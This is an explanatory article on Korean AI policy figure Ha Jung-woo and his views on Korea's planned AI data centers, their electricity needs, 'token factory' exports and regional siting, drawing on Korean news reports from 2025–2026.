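# Ha Jung-woo on AI data centers, electricity and regional AI hubs

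## Ha Jung-woo's offices and Korea's data center plans

Ha Jung-woo is a South Korean computer scientist who led AI research at the internet company Naver and then became the country's first senior presidential secretary for AI. Since 31 August 2026 he has been standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy across ministries. Much of what he says in public is about AI data centers and the electricity they need. The government plans to build 18.4 gigawatts of them by 2035, roughly nine times what Korea had in 2024. Ha was out of government when the president announced this plan, so it does not necessarily reflect his views.

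### From Naver to the presidential office

Ha earned his three degrees, all in computer science, at Seoul National University. He then spent nine years in Naver's AI division, where he led the development and commercial launch of the company's Korean large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The Korea Times (2025) reported that by the time of his appointment he was already known as a vocal advocate of AI sovereignty, the view that Korea needs its own AI capability. In lectures, he had urged the state to secure AI accelerators (the chips that run AI computations) and pass them to domestic firms, which would release their models as open source in return. He was therefore interested in hardware before his appointment, though at Naver he had authority only over one company's research.

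President Lee Jae-myung appointed Ha to a new secretary post on 15 June 2025. The post covered investment and policy for AI infrastructure, and Ha reported to the president's chief of staff for policy. His authority was mostly over policy design. According to Digital Today, the secretary drew up the national strategy and the Ministry of Science and ICT carried it out. The ministry was responsible for the large projects, such as the National AI Computing Center.

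He did have one way to influence the other ministries. According to the government's AI action plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the AI secretary chaired a council of the ministries' chief AI officers, who hold vice-minister rank. The council discussed the plan before a first draft appeared in November 2025, after three months and about a hundred meetings. The first of the plan's twelve fields is an "AI highway", the government's name for computing infrastructure.

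Ha held the post for ten and a half months. Lee approved his resignation on 28 April 2026, and a day later the governing Democratic Party presented him as its recruit for a parliamentary by-election in Busan's Buk-gu Gap district. People in the industry were unhappy. One cloud company official told Digital Today that the decision was "extremely bewildering" when the national AI ecosystem was only beginning to take shape. Others guessed that Ha had reached the limits of what a presidential aide can do and wanted to work on the legislation instead.

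Ha narrowly lost the 3 June by-election in Busan. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Expelled from his party, Han Dong-hoon storms back with Busan by-election win* reports that, with all ballots counted, Han Dong-hoon, a former conservative party leader running as an independent, won 42.96 percent of the vote, Ha 41.26 percent and the conservative party's candidate, Park Min-shik, 15.76 percent. 뉴스토마토's *한동훈, 부산 북갑 당선…"북구 발전·보수 재건 완수할 것"* (2026) gives the election commission's figures as 35,056 votes for Han Dong-hoon and 33,664 for Ha, a gap of 1,392.

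Ha's old post and the vice chair's seat at the strategy committee both stayed empty over the summer. The vice chair, Lim Mun-yeong, had also left to run in a by-election. ZDNet Korea's reporter 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, noted that the science ministry had to do much of the work of coordinating AI policy during those months, on top of its own projects. The data center plan dates from the same period.

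### Units, and where Korea started

An AI data center, often shortened to AIDC in Korea, is a building full of AI chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. The chips are used for training and inference. Training builds a model from data, which can take weeks or months of continuous computing. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request or move a robot, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

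The output in both cases is counted in tokens. Ha explained in a speech on 2 September 2026 that a token is the basic unit in which an AI processes and produces text, images or program code, as 최 (2026), in *[현장] 하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"⋯소버린 AI '전력'까지 넓혔다* reported for the news site inews24. He also counts a robot's movements as tokens, so he calls the data center a "token factory".

Planners measure the size of a data center by the most electricity it can draw, though a center usually runs somewhat below that capacity. A gigawatt (GW) measures power at a given moment, and one large nuclear reactor supplies about that much. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy used over time, and a constant draw of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year. A United Nations University institute estimated that the world's data centers consumed about 448 TWh in 2025, an average draw of about 51 GW.

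Korea's starting point was small by that standard. At least 325 data centers of all kinds were running there in 2024, with a combined capacity of a little over 2 GW, according to *수요 불분명 '3대 메가' 데이터센터, 35년까지 9배 확장?* (손, 2026), a critical report for the news site Pressian that also gives the UN institute's estimate. That is an average of about 6 megawatts (0.006 GW) each. A 1 GW site of the kind now planned would have the capacity of about 160 such centers.

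Most of these buildings stand in or near the capital. In December 2024 the Seoul metropolitan area held 72.9 percent of Korea's private data centers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If 100km Away from Capital Area, Circuit Fees Increase*. Nor was the pattern about to correct itself. A year earlier, in October 2023, the trade ministry had counted 732 new data centers due for completion by 2029 and found 82 percent of them around the capital, as Lee, in *Gov't plans to decentralize data centers away from capital*, reported. (732 is more than twice the number running in 2024, so quite a few of those projects probably existed only on paper. The share is more informative than the count.)

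Grid planners dislike data centers clustering around Seoul. The centers draw a great deal of power around the clock, so the network has to carry more electricity into an already crowded region, which raises transmission costs. The government also held that this strains the grid and could, at worst, cause a blackout.

A second worry concerns the data. In October 2022 a battery fire at an SK C&C data center in Pangyo, just south of Seoul, knocked out the servers of Kakao, which runs Korea's dominant messaging app, and its main services were down for several days. The outage greatly strengthened the push to move data centers out of the capital. But it is weaker evidence about the grid than its prominence in the debate suggests, because the cause was a fire inside one building and spare transmission capacity would not have helped.

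Operators had their own reasons to stay in the capital area. Moving a 40-megawatt data center about 100 km outside it adds 5 billion won a year in fees for dedicated communication lines, according to industry figures in The Asia Business Daily, and slows the connection. The center's tenants pay those fees, and the industry warned that they would either lose profit or pass the cost on to their users.

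### The plan of 29 June 2026

On 29 June 2026 President Lee presented three "mega-projects" at a public briefing at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential compound in Seoul. One is for semiconductors, one for physical AI (AI that controls robots, vehicles and factory machines) and one for AI data centers. Han (2026), in *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'*, set out the data center part for the business daily Edaily. It has two phases:

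- 8.4 GW by 2029, for about 550 trillion won;
- another 10 GW by 2035, which brings the total to 18.4 GW and the cost to about 1,000 trillion won.

Herald Business converts the 550 trillion won to $356 billion. The government wants to spread the new data centers across the provinces, and at the briefing the energy minister promised to supply them with at least 8 GW of power in time.

The first phase requires faster construction than the second. If the builders have until the end of 2029, they must add about 2.4 GW a year, so each year would bring more capacity than the whole country had in 2024. Pressian reports a tighter schedule, in which the centers start running in 2029, leaving about two and a half years to build them. The second phase requires less than 2 GW a year. The two phases total 18.4 GW, more than a third of the average combined power draw of the world's data centers in 2025.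 This comparison makes the Korean figure look slightly larger than it should, because it compares a maximum with an average.

The first phase costs about 65 trillion won per gigawatt. If the second phase's total is 1,000 trillion won, it would cost about 45 trillion per gigawatt, nearly a third less. The planners may expect chips to get cheaper, or the 1,000 trillion may just be a round number. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, spoke of "more than" 1,000 trillion won, which would narrow the difference.

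Either way, the old complaint about line fees looks minor beside these sums. Scaled up crudely from 40 megawatts to a gigawatt, the extra fees come to 125 billion won a year, or about 0.2 percent of the cost of building that much capacity. This comparison does not make the complaint about slower connections any less serious.

Sources disagree about who will invest the 550 trillion won. Herald Business, summarizing Bae, wrote that the government would. *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), the presidential office's own account, attributes the sum to the participating companies, SK, GS and Naver, and quotes the president on making sure that "bold corporate investments" bear fruit. The second account fits the details better, because the companies' pledges, as Edaily's Han lists them, add up exactly to the official target: 5 GW from the SK group,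 2.4 GW from GS and 1 GW from Naver, Ha's former employer.

SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said his group would build 5 GW first, in places where it already has land and power, and 10 GW afterwards. SK would then own about four-fifths of the 18.4 GW in the government's national target for 2035. The later 10 GW equal the entire second phase, so more than half of the national target is a single company's stated intention.

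The presidential account puts the combined cost of the three mega-projects at 1,558 trillion won, including 800 trillion for semiconductor plants. That leaves 758 trillion, which is less than the 1,000 trillion for data centers, so the total seems to include only the first phase.

Kim Byung-kwon, who heads the Green Transition Institute, a Korean think tank, told Pressian that he does not expect domestic demand to grow anywhere near enough to need this capacity. He said SK and GS do not own enough AI chips to fill such data centers and concluded that they probably mean to lease the buildings to foreign technology companies. His doubt has some support, because the official 8.4 GW target is the sum of what three companies offered to build, not an estimate of what Korean users will need.

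Ha held no office on the day of the briefing. He had lost his election 26 days earlier, and neither Theresia nor Han mentions him in their accounts of the event. Bae called data centers "token factories" there, two months before Ha used the phrase in his September speech. The follow-up also began without Ha. Kim (2026) reported in *Government Task Force Launched to Support AI Data Center Mega-Projects* that by mid-July the government had launched a task force of several ministries to sort out sites, power, water and financing for the data centers.

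It is hard to tell how much of the plan ministries had prepared before Ha resigned. His office was responsible for AI infrastructure until two months before the announcement, so he probably saw some of it. But the people in office in June decided to announce these figures on this timetable.

### Back in government

Over the summer Ha gave lectures as a private citizen. On 18 July he closed the Jeju summer forum of the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, before some 400 businesspeople. Segye Ilbo's reporter 김 (2026) summarizes his argument there as a call for data centers that create high value at low cost, in *하정우 “우리가 가야 할 길은 부가가치가 큰 AIDC”*. On 28 August he spoke in the southwestern city of Gwangju about AI chips and the region's future. A different reporter named 김 (2026) covered that talk for the Electronic Times in *하정우 “에너지, AI·반도체·모빌리티, 우주산업 연결해 전남광주를 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 축으로”*.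 Both talks show his views but did not commit the government to anything.

Two days after the Gwangju lecture, the presidential office named him vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, and he took up the post on 31 August. A presidential decree of 4 September 2025 created the committee to replace a weaker body from the previous administration. *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim, compares the two. The old committee already dealt with infrastructure such as data centers. The new one can also set the long-term national strategy, coordinate AI policies and projects between ministries, and check whether ministries carry them out. It has up to 50 members and three vice chairs, and the decree made the private-sector vice chair's job full-time.

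On paper, the committee is powerful. MLex's *South Korea enacts regulation on reorganized national AI strategy committee* (2025) calls it the highest-level body for reviewing and deciding national AI policy, and the president chairs it. Ha's share of that power is less clear. He is one of three vice chairs, and the science ministry still runs the large AI projects. His old job as secretary, which included settling priorities between ministries, went on the same day to Lee Hae-min, a member of parliament who had worked at Google.

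The presidential office also created a separate adviser post for the mega-projects and appointed Lee Won-ju, who had been the energy ministry's head of energy transition policy. People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that dividing responsibility among the presidential office, committee and ministry could work well if each kept to its role. If their roles overlap, several bodies may end up reviewing the same project.

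In his inaugural address, Ha pledged to support all three mega-projects in the June plan, strengthen coordination across the government to connect chips, physical AI and data centers in one ecosystem, and remove practical obstacles to regional projects. According to inews24 reporter 안 (2026), in *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"*, he also said he would check in person whether the mega-projects lead to actual business, investment and industrial growth. The address, as reported, contains no gigawatt figure and no change to the timetable.

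The pledge to check is probably the most concrete of these, since it matches a power the decree gives the committee. A week later, on 8 September, Ha said he would reorganize the committee around projects with clear results instead of standing subcommittees. In *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*, 안 (2026) also reports his view that the government provides laws, institutions and budget, while companies do the building and pay for the research and development. On that view, how fast the 8.4 GW of data centers is built depends largely on SK, GS and Naver. Ha can press ministries to move faster on their behalf and report that a project is late, but none of the committee's listed powers lets him order a company to build.

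## What Ha says AI data centers are for

Ha describes an AI data center as a token factory, which uses electricity, water, data and GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) to produce tokens. Its output includes robot movements, because the model produces them as tokens, as it does text. Ha said in September that if Korea could supply the tokens that run robots in shipyards and car plants around the world, it would be on the way to becoming an "intelligence exporter", as 최 reported for inews24.

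An ordinary data center stores and processes other people's data, and its owner charges for space, power or computing time. The owner of Ha's token factory would run AI models and sell their output. The two buildings could look the same, and an American company that rents a Korean site to run its own model also makes tokens in Korea. A token factory therefore differs from a rental business in who owns the models and chips and who bills the customer.

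Others used this vocabulary before Ha. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, repeatedly used the phrase "AI factory" at its March 2026 conference, according to PwC Korea's *NVIDIA가 여는 AI 생태계의 미래* (2026). In April SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, spoke of "factories producing intelligence". On 2 July Yoo Young-sang, who chairs the SK group's AI committee, called for Korea to become a "token exporter", according to 정's *유영상 SK AI위원장 "韓 반도체 넘어 '토큰' 수출국 돼야 AI 3강 가능해"* (2026). Yoo complained that Korea sells memory chips, a component, and spends the money on finished tokens from abroad. Ha adds a condition, insisting that Korea should not rely on renting out the buildings for its income.

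### Sovereign AI, from electricity to use

When Ha joined the presidential office in June 2025, Daum's *South Korea to pour $735 bn into developing sovereign AI* described the goal as AI built on Korean language and data. Ha now calls that too narrow. In July 2026 he said that sovereign AI means taking the lead in as many layers as possible: electricity, semiconductors, GPUs, data centers, data, basic technology and applications. In September he said it covers everything from electricity to use. Because Korea cannot do everything itself, he said, it should build the capabilities it can and be able to fill the gaps with foreign partners on its own initiative.

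This is partly a change of vocabulary, since Ha was already urging the state to buy AI chips for domestic firms before he entered government. The definition is also rather easy to meet, since a Korean data center full of American chips could count as sovereign if Korea chose the supplier and bargained well. Ha set a stricter goal on his first day as vice chair, when, according to Financial News (2026), he spoke of Korean AI that does not depend on specific foreign technology for GPUs, power or data.

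Ha cites a recent case of a foreign government cutting off the supply of AI. The United States put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the top models of the American company Anthropic, and lifted them after 18 days. Ha compared this to the way states once managed nuclear weapons and concluded that a country needs at least one outstanding AI of its own. He warned again on 31 August that such controls could return at any time, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026).

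The episode is a good reason to keep a capable Korean model, but a weaker reason to build gigawatts of data center capacity for export, because a fallback model for domestic users would need far less.

Ha says Korea's bargaining power comes from its memory chips and the data its manufacturers hold. Yoo puts Korea's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the type that AI chips need, at about 80 percent. That is a strong position, but Korea's chipmakers also need Nvidia's orders, and withholding memory would quickly hurt them.

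### The argument and the four speeches

Ha made his case for exporting intelligence in pieces, over four talks. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI data centers use Korean electricity, water and land.
2. If Korea rents them to foreign technology companies, little of the value stays in the country.
3. Tokens made for shipbuilding, cars, chips or biotechnology, where Korea has expertise and data, earn more than general-purpose ones.
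4. Korea should therefore run its own models in these data centers and sell the output abroad.

At the Jeju business forum on 18 July, Ha warned that Korea must not supply cheap electricity and water merely for Big Tech's benefit, according to Financial News reporter 조 (2026), whose *하정우 "AI, 핵무기처럼 전략자산화...韓 메모리 반도체, 강력한 카드"* is the fullest account of the speech. He wanted Korea itself to operate data centers that make high-value tokens, and he thought those built for inference had the best prospects.

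Ha also said, in 김's report for Segye Ilbo, that the large technology companies are working to lower the price of each token. He probably reasoned that a latecomer earns little from a product that keeps getting cheaper, and so should make something customers will pay more for. Yoo is more optimistic, and expects cheaper tokens to increase use so much that the whole market grows. Both may be right, but a growing market with falling prices mainly benefits whoever has the lowest costs, and Korea has not shown that its costs are the lowest.

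Three days later Ha lectured to the administrative staff of the Jogye Order, Korea's largest Buddhist order. Most of his advice was about digitizing scriptures and sermons, but he also spoke about local governments, which were competing for data centers by offering subsidized power and land. He argued in Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo* that who uses the computing power, and for what, matters more than whether a region has the building. He wanted Korea to develop cloud and software companies as well as hardware, because without its own models and the skill to run large data centers, it would keep paying fees to foreign platforms.

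Ha gave his first outside speech as vice chair on 2 September, a keynote at a National Assembly forum on robots. In it he introduced robot actions, the definition of AI sovereignty and the conditions he would set for data center operators. He also made the point about renting more mildly, saying that renting *alone* would make it hard to keep the added value in Korea.

He applied the argument to the government's own plan at the committee's anniversary briefing on 8 September. He said Korea was securing many data centers through the mega-projects but did not intend to go into the rental business with them, according to 안's report. He acknowledged that Korean designers of AI chips, though growing fast, were bringing products to market too slowly, and that industry needed to adopt AI faster. He named the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates as countries that also want to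 export complete AI systems, from chips to applications, according to Money Today's *Ha Jeong-woo* (2026).

### How much value rent leaves in Korea

"Renting" can mean two different businesses. A landlord can supply the building, power and cooling while the tenant brings the chips, or a Korean operator can buy the chips and sell computing time on them.

The distinction matters because of what data centers spend money on. An Jae-man (2026) argued in *토큰 수출국이 되려면, 토큰 공장의 진짜 주인이어야*, a column for the Electronic Times, that such a data center's largest yearly cost is the GPUs' loss of value, ahead of electricity or the building. An runs VESSL AI, a Korean company that sells software for running AI on GPUs, so he has an interest in the question. Baek Jun-ho, who heads the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI and promotes chips that save power, instead said at the Jeju forum that all data center costs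 are connected with energy, according to Edaily's *백준호 퓨리오사AI "AI 경쟁력은 전력…에너지 줄이는 칩이 승부처"* (2026).

A rough calculation supports An. In Asia Business Daily's *Special Lecture at Korea-China Parliamentary Alliance Policy Seminar*, Chey estimated the cost of building one gigawatt at about $50 billion, or some 72 trillion won. If half of that buys chips that last five years, the chips lose about 7 trillion won in value each year. Electricity for a gigawatt running all year would cost about a quarter as much, 1.75 trillion won, at an assumed 200 won per kilowatt-hour.

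So if the foreign tenant owns the chips, the Korean landlord has no share in the largest part of the business. The landlord also avoids the largest risk, since chips lose value whether or not customers come. Korean engineers may miss out on experience too. According to An, nobody learns these skills from a manual: network design, recovery from failures, control of power and cooling, and keeping expensive chips busy.

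Ha calls foreign-run data centers a clear achievement. But he rejects the common defense that Korea profits from them anyway by selling the memory, because Korean chipmakers would make those sales wherever the data centers stood.

Ha's premise therefore holds best when Korea leases out buildings, and is much weaker when a Korean company owns the chips, runs the site and sells computing time to foreigners, because that company keeps a large share of the revenue even if the models are American. An wants the state to score applicants for support on how many of the chips Korean firms own, how many of the operating staff work in Korea, how steadily the equipment runs and whether the software is Korean. Those criteria would serve Ha's goal better than a ban on "renting".

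### Whether Korean tokens would sell

The claim that specialized tokens earn more has the least evidence. Ha cites no price, contract or foreign customer in any account of the four talks.

He does have some candidates. Shin Jin-woo, a professor at the technical university KAIST who heads the committee's technology subcommittee, said at the September briefing that his side had developed a robot model this year that surpassed Nvidia's. He was asking for more GPUs when he said this, and Money Today's report cites no test to support the claim. Ha added that some Korean companies already offer their models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers anywhere can use many models. Customers can buy access to the models listed there, but a listing doesn't show whether any do.

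On 31 August Ha himself asked whether the government's project to build national AI models "remains viable" and how it could narrow the gap with the leaders. Eight days later he said that both rounds of the project had shortcomings and that its evaluation methods needed to improve.

In a December 2025 interview with Asia Business Daily, Ha argued that middle powers do not choose an AI partner on price and performance alone, and that security worries about China give Korea an opening. It seems plausible that governments would accept a weaker model for security reasons, but less obvious that a shipyard would.

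For now, American companies supply much of the hardware. The committee says it got Korean-made AI chips included in the data center plan, according to Financial News' *Supporting South Korea's Leap as an Indispensable Global AI Power* (2026). But The Jakarta Post's *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* (2026) reported that SK Telecom plans to open a 2-gigawatt data center with Nvidia chips in 2027. Naver is expanding its Sejong site to 200 megawatts with roughly 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future*. If both count toward the 8.4 gigawatts planned for the first phase, Nvidia chips would account for about a quarter of that capacity. At Naver's ratio of GPUs to power, the whole phase would need about 4 million GPUs.

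Distance is a separate problem for robot tokens. Light takes about 45 milliseconds to travel 9,000 kilometers of optical fiber, roughly the distance from Korea to California, so a round trip takes at least 90. That is fine for a chatbot or for planning a robot's next job, but slow for correcting its grip. Ha told the National Assembly forum that robots need data centers close by. For a shipyard abroad, the model would have to run in the robot or near it. Korea could still earn money by selling the robots and the models, and at Jeju Ha spoke of putting the intelligence into robots. But much of the inference, and the electricity for it, would then move abroad, so this kind of export gives Korea little reason to build inference capacity at home beyond what its own factories need.

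The same problem affects his complaint about undersea cables. He said on 2 September that Korea wants to export more tokens than anyone but has an unpaved road of one or two lanes where it needs a highway. He considers the country's cable network weak, with too few direct routes across the Pacific, and called for large investment. The volume of tokens is not a convincing reason for it, because a token of text takes up a few bytes and even a billion of them a second would use a tiny part of one modern cable. Shorter routes and spare cables in case one breaks are better reasons, but they would help an American company renting a Korean data center just as much as a Korean exporter.

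### American demand and the Hankyoreh 21 criticism

In the same September speech, Ha said Korea has to secure data centers quickly, by 2029, to attract AI demand from the United States and elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with his warning about renting. American companies are short of places with enough power to run their own models, so the demand he wants to attract is largely for space.

Others in government and industry have spoken more plainly about foreign demand. In a Q&A published on the day of the June announcement, SK Telecom answered the question of whether its group's 15 gigawatts suited the domestic market with a forecast that the United States alone would be 15 gigawatts short in 2030. It also said it was discussing partnerships with global firms. Energy minister Kim Sung-hwan said on the radio on 3 July that companies unable to get power in America were coming to Korea.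 President Lee promised business leaders in San Francisco a hub that would reliably provide "the core infrastructure needed by the global AI ecosystem" (Lee, 2026, *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*).

The news magazine Hankyoreh 21 collected the SK and Kim statements in *데이터센터가 많다고 AI 강국이 아니다* (2026), two days before Ha spoke at Jeju. It argues that foreign technology companies will benefit while Korea bears the strain on electricity and groundwater, the noise and the environmental damage. In June, before the plan came out, the industry association had forecast that the power available for computing equipment in Korean data centers would grow from 1.1 gigawatts in 2025 to 1.6 in 2029. Even allowing for cooling, which that figure excludes, it is far below the plan. The magazine also notes that many Americans do not want data centers, and that opposition and other obstacles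 delayed or stopped at least 75 American projects in the first quarter of 2026.

Its cautionary example is Ireland, where about 120 data centers use 23 percent of the country's electricity. Friends of the Earth Ireland, an environmental group, estimates that they added an average of 360 euros to each household's power bills between 2015 and 2023. That is about 40 euros a year. A fair account would also have to include the jobs and taxes from the offices the companies opened in Ireland.

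Ha agrees with much of Hankyoreh 21's argument. The magazine holds that the companies with their own models take most of the value and that data center leasing sits lower in the chain, and Ha told the business audience at Jeju something similar. But the magazine doubts that Korea should build on this scale at all, while Ha wants the data centers built quickly and put to better use.

His solution is to accept foreign demand on conditions, such as the use of Korean chips and servers. Foreign tenants could then pay for capacity that Korean models take over later. For that to happen, the tenants would have to leave or Korean companies would have to reserve part of each site, and Ha has not said publicly how large that part should be. The companies are adopting his vocabulary. In October Jeong Seok-geun, who runs SK Telecom's AI business, also called AI data centers token factories, according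 to ZDNet Korea's *데이터창고 넘어 'AI토큰 공장'으로 "한국에 기회 왔다"* (2026). He named earning steady profits as one of the industry's next problems, and a long lease to a large foreign tenant is one of the simplest ways to do that.

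## Where Ha would build data centers, and what regions should get

In his speech of 2 September 2026, Ha argued that Korea should build both very large data centers for training AI models and small or medium-sized ones beside industrial parks to do the inference for the robots and machines there. Some of the smaller ones would be modular, meaning a factory builds them in units and the operator assembles them on site. In 최's account, Ha named no locations or capacities for either kind.

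The government was already considering a similar layout when Ha took office. Asia Business Daily's *New Administration to Establish Industry-Specific AI Centers* describes a June 2025 proposal by President Lee's transition team for a "mega AI cluster" in central Korea to develop large models. It would be linked to specialized centers elsewhere: culture around Seoul, science in Daejeon and Sejong, advanced manufacturing in the south and energy in the southwest. The transition team sorted its regional centers by industry, while Ha sorts data centers mainly by how quickly they must return answers.

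### Why latency matters to robots

Latency, the delay between sending a request and getting the answer, hardly matters when training a model, because nobody outside is waiting for a reply. Engineers load the data, let the training run for weeks and copy out the finished model. The chips have to be close together because they constantly exchange results, but the data center can be anywhere with enough electricity.

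A robot that corrects its grip 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds for each correction. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so a signal from a shipyard in Ulsan, on the southeast coast, to a data center in Seoul and back would spend about 4 milliseconds traveling. Network equipment adds more delay, and the model has to compute its answer in the time left. Putting the data center next to the shipyard would eliminate almost all of the travel time.

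Ha's argument is sound for this kind of work, but the range of tasks it covers may be fairly narrow. The fastest corrections will probably stay on a computer inside the robot, because factories don't want a moving arm to depend on a network connection. Korea is small enough that slower decisions, such as which part to fetch next, could come from a data center anywhere in the country. Ha's argument therefore applies to the remaining tasks, which need more computing power than the robot has and a faster response than a distant data center can give.

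A data center beside a factory has other advantages, since it can keep working if someone cuts the long-distance line and production data can stay on site. Kim Hyun-chul, who heads the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association, wants factories, hospitals and local governments to process their data where they produce it. He suggests looking for sites among closed schools and Korea's roughly 520 aging industrial complexes. If every one of those complexes got a 6-megawatt center, the average size in 2024, they would add about 3 GW, more than the country's total data center capacity that year, though the factories might not have enough work for them.

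Ha's two categories leave out a lot of ordinary AI use, such as chatbots, coding and office work. This kind of inference doesn't need to happen near a factory, so operators could run it in the very large centers. It is also much of what foreign customers want. So the sites Ha describes as training centers would probably also run a lot of inference, some of it for American companies.

### Using electricity where it is generated

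Ha also proposed "local production for local consumption" (*jisan-jiso* in Korean), which means using electricity in the region that generates it. Many of Korea's big power plants are far from Seoul and send their output there over long transmission lines. A data center near a plant uses some of that power locally, so the country needs fewer new lines. People who live beside the plants and pylons also get some industry in return.

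He doesn't treat this as a substitute for the grid, and in the same speech he called for investment in power generation, transmission and distribution lines, battery storage and backup supplies. A data center beside a solar farm would need some of these every night.

The government applies the principle selectively. On 29 June the energy ministry said that power from Honam, the southwestern region around Gwangju, should supply local chip plants as well as the capital, as reported by 이 (2026), in *[메가프로젝트] 기후장관 "서남권 반도체 공장에 전력 6.3GW·용수 65만톤 적기 공급"*. It promised 6.3 GW to those plants, about 8 GW to data centers in the provinces, and 15 GW to the chip plants at Yongin, just south of Seoul. The biggest new load is therefore still going to the capital area, and data centers in the southwest will have to share the local supply with chip plants.

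Japan's government will apply the same idea more directly by giving priority to data center sites near power plants and substations, as inews24 reported on 3 December, because building a new transmission line can take years. Korea has concentrated on moving data centers away from Seoul, which doesn't guarantee that the new location has power to spare. But its energy ministry has promised to disclose the spare capacity at 345-kilovolt substations, the large ones on the main transmission network, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils power, infrastructure plans to back megaprojects*. Companies could use that information to look for sites much as they would in Japan.

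### Ulsan: SK and Amazon

On 20 June 2025, five days after joining the presidential office, Ha moderated a meeting between President Lee and business leaders in Ulsan. The meeting marked the launch of a 100-megawatt AI data center by the SK group and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Lee said it could become a model for high-tech industry outside the capital area, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Holds AI Roundtable in Ulsan*.

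The project costs 7 trillion won, including $4 billion from Amazon. According to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT "Actively Considering Expansion of Investment Tax Credits"*, construction was scheduled to start in September 2025, with the first 41 megawatts running in November 2027 and the whole site in February 2029. Building 0.1 GW would therefore take almost three and a half years. The first phase of the June 2026 plan is equivalent to 84 such centers in about the same time, though companies can build many at once.

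Power was a large part of Ulsan's appeal. SK Gas runs a gas-fired plant near the site that can help supply it, according to Daum's *SK Group, AWS join hands to build $5.13 billion AI data center*. Ha Min-yong, who ran SK Telecom's AI data center business and is a different person from Ha Jung-woo, also cited the city's energy supply and its communication links to the capital. In Asia Business Daily's *AI Data Centers Need Regional Decentralization...Government-Level Incentives Required*, he asked for cheaper electricity, local tax relief or subsidies for operators that move to the regions. Ha Jung-woo also supports such help, but wants something in return.

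Ulsan is a manufacturing city, so the location suits Ha's plan for inference near factories, but the ownership suits it less well. SK Group (2025) described a 15-year deal in which SK provides the infrastructure for an AWS "AI Zone". SK gains experience and income, and Korean customers can use the computing, but Amazon runs the cloud service. This is rather close to the rental business Ha warned against a year later. He can't have had much influence on the deal, since SK and Amazon announced it within days of his appointment.

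Ulsan showed that a large cloud company will go to a region where power is available, but Amazon chose the capital area for its next investment. In October 2025, while Ha was still the president's AI secretary, AWS's chief executive told Lee that the company would put another 7 trillion won into Incheon and Gyeonggi, the city and province next to Seoul. Smart City Korea (2025) reports that this includes new AI data centers.

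### Gwangju and South Jeolla

The other regional plan Ha has discussed in detail is for Gwangju and the surrounding province of South Jeolla. The two competed for AI projects. In October 2025, after news of an SK and OpenAI data center in South Jeolla, civic groups in Gwangju worried that the city would miss out on investment. Lee Byung-hun, a senior official of a committee for developing the region, wanted the National AI Computing Center in Gwangju, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byunghun* (2025). South Jeolla also got that project, worth 2 trillion won, as Smart City Korea (2026) reports. Construction of the province's first data center, in Jangseong, began in December 2025.

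Ha spoke in Gwangju on 28 August 2026, at the invitation of the agency that runs the city's AI industry program. He said that memory chips, data and electricity would decide who is competitive in AI. South Jeolla has the power supply, while Gwangju has data centers and facilities for testing AI products. According to Herald Business, he argued that if semiconductors connected the two, one region could provide all three. He wants to combine Gwangju's AI and vehicle industries with South Jeolla's energy and industrial base, and Kim's headline also includes the space industry.

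The proposal makes good sense for electricity and computing. Signals take about a millisecond to travel from a factory in Gwangju to a data center 100 kilometers away and back, so the city can benefit from the data center without hosting it. Ha's proposal gives both places a role, which is better than having them bid for the same project.

The part about semiconductors is weaker. Memory chips are small and easy to ship, so a data center gains little from being near the plant that makes them. A local chip industry could still help by bringing in engineers and testing new AI chips in Gwangju's data centers. But chip plants need huge amounts of power and water, and the conservative opposition doubts that the southwest has enough of either, or enough skilled workers. Its lawmakers also argue that companies should choose their own factory sites.

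### What operators would owe the region

Ha wants the national and local governments to offer data center operators power, water, land, tax relief and lighter regulation. In return, he said in the September speech, operators should:

- use Korean AI chips and servers, and contribute to local industry;
- provide cheap computing to local schools, startups and research institutes;
- hire local people;
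- reuse the waste heat from cooling;
- help keep the regional grid stable.

Ha's reason was that data centers do not employ many people. The conditions are therefore very important, because a region that gives away land and tax revenue can't count on wages to make up for it.

Cheap computing could be the most valuable benefit. The first phase might hold roughly 4 million GPUs, and one percent of those would be about 40,000, compared with the 50,000 that the government was aiming for in its national AI program in June 2025. Schools and startups can use computing from anywhere, though, so the host region would benefit only if operators reserved it for local users. Many of those users would also need software and people who know how to use it.

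Hiring locally is hard because most of the experts live around Seoul. A researcher at the market analysis firm IDC Korea warned in 비즈한국's *Why the Push to Move 'Power-Hungry' AI Data Centers to Rural Areas* that staff shortages would get worse as AI data centers became more demanding. A hiring quota would therefore need to come with training programs. Waste heat is useful only if nearby homes, greenhouses or factories need it, which favors the small centers at industrial parks over a giant site in the countryside.

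The training centers could help the grid more easily. When power is short, an operator can save a training run, pause it for an hour and continue later. Inference that keeps a production line moving can't be paused, so a center running it would need batteries to reduce its use of the grid. Pausing training also leaves expensive chips idle, so operators would want payment or a clear rule that applies to everyone.

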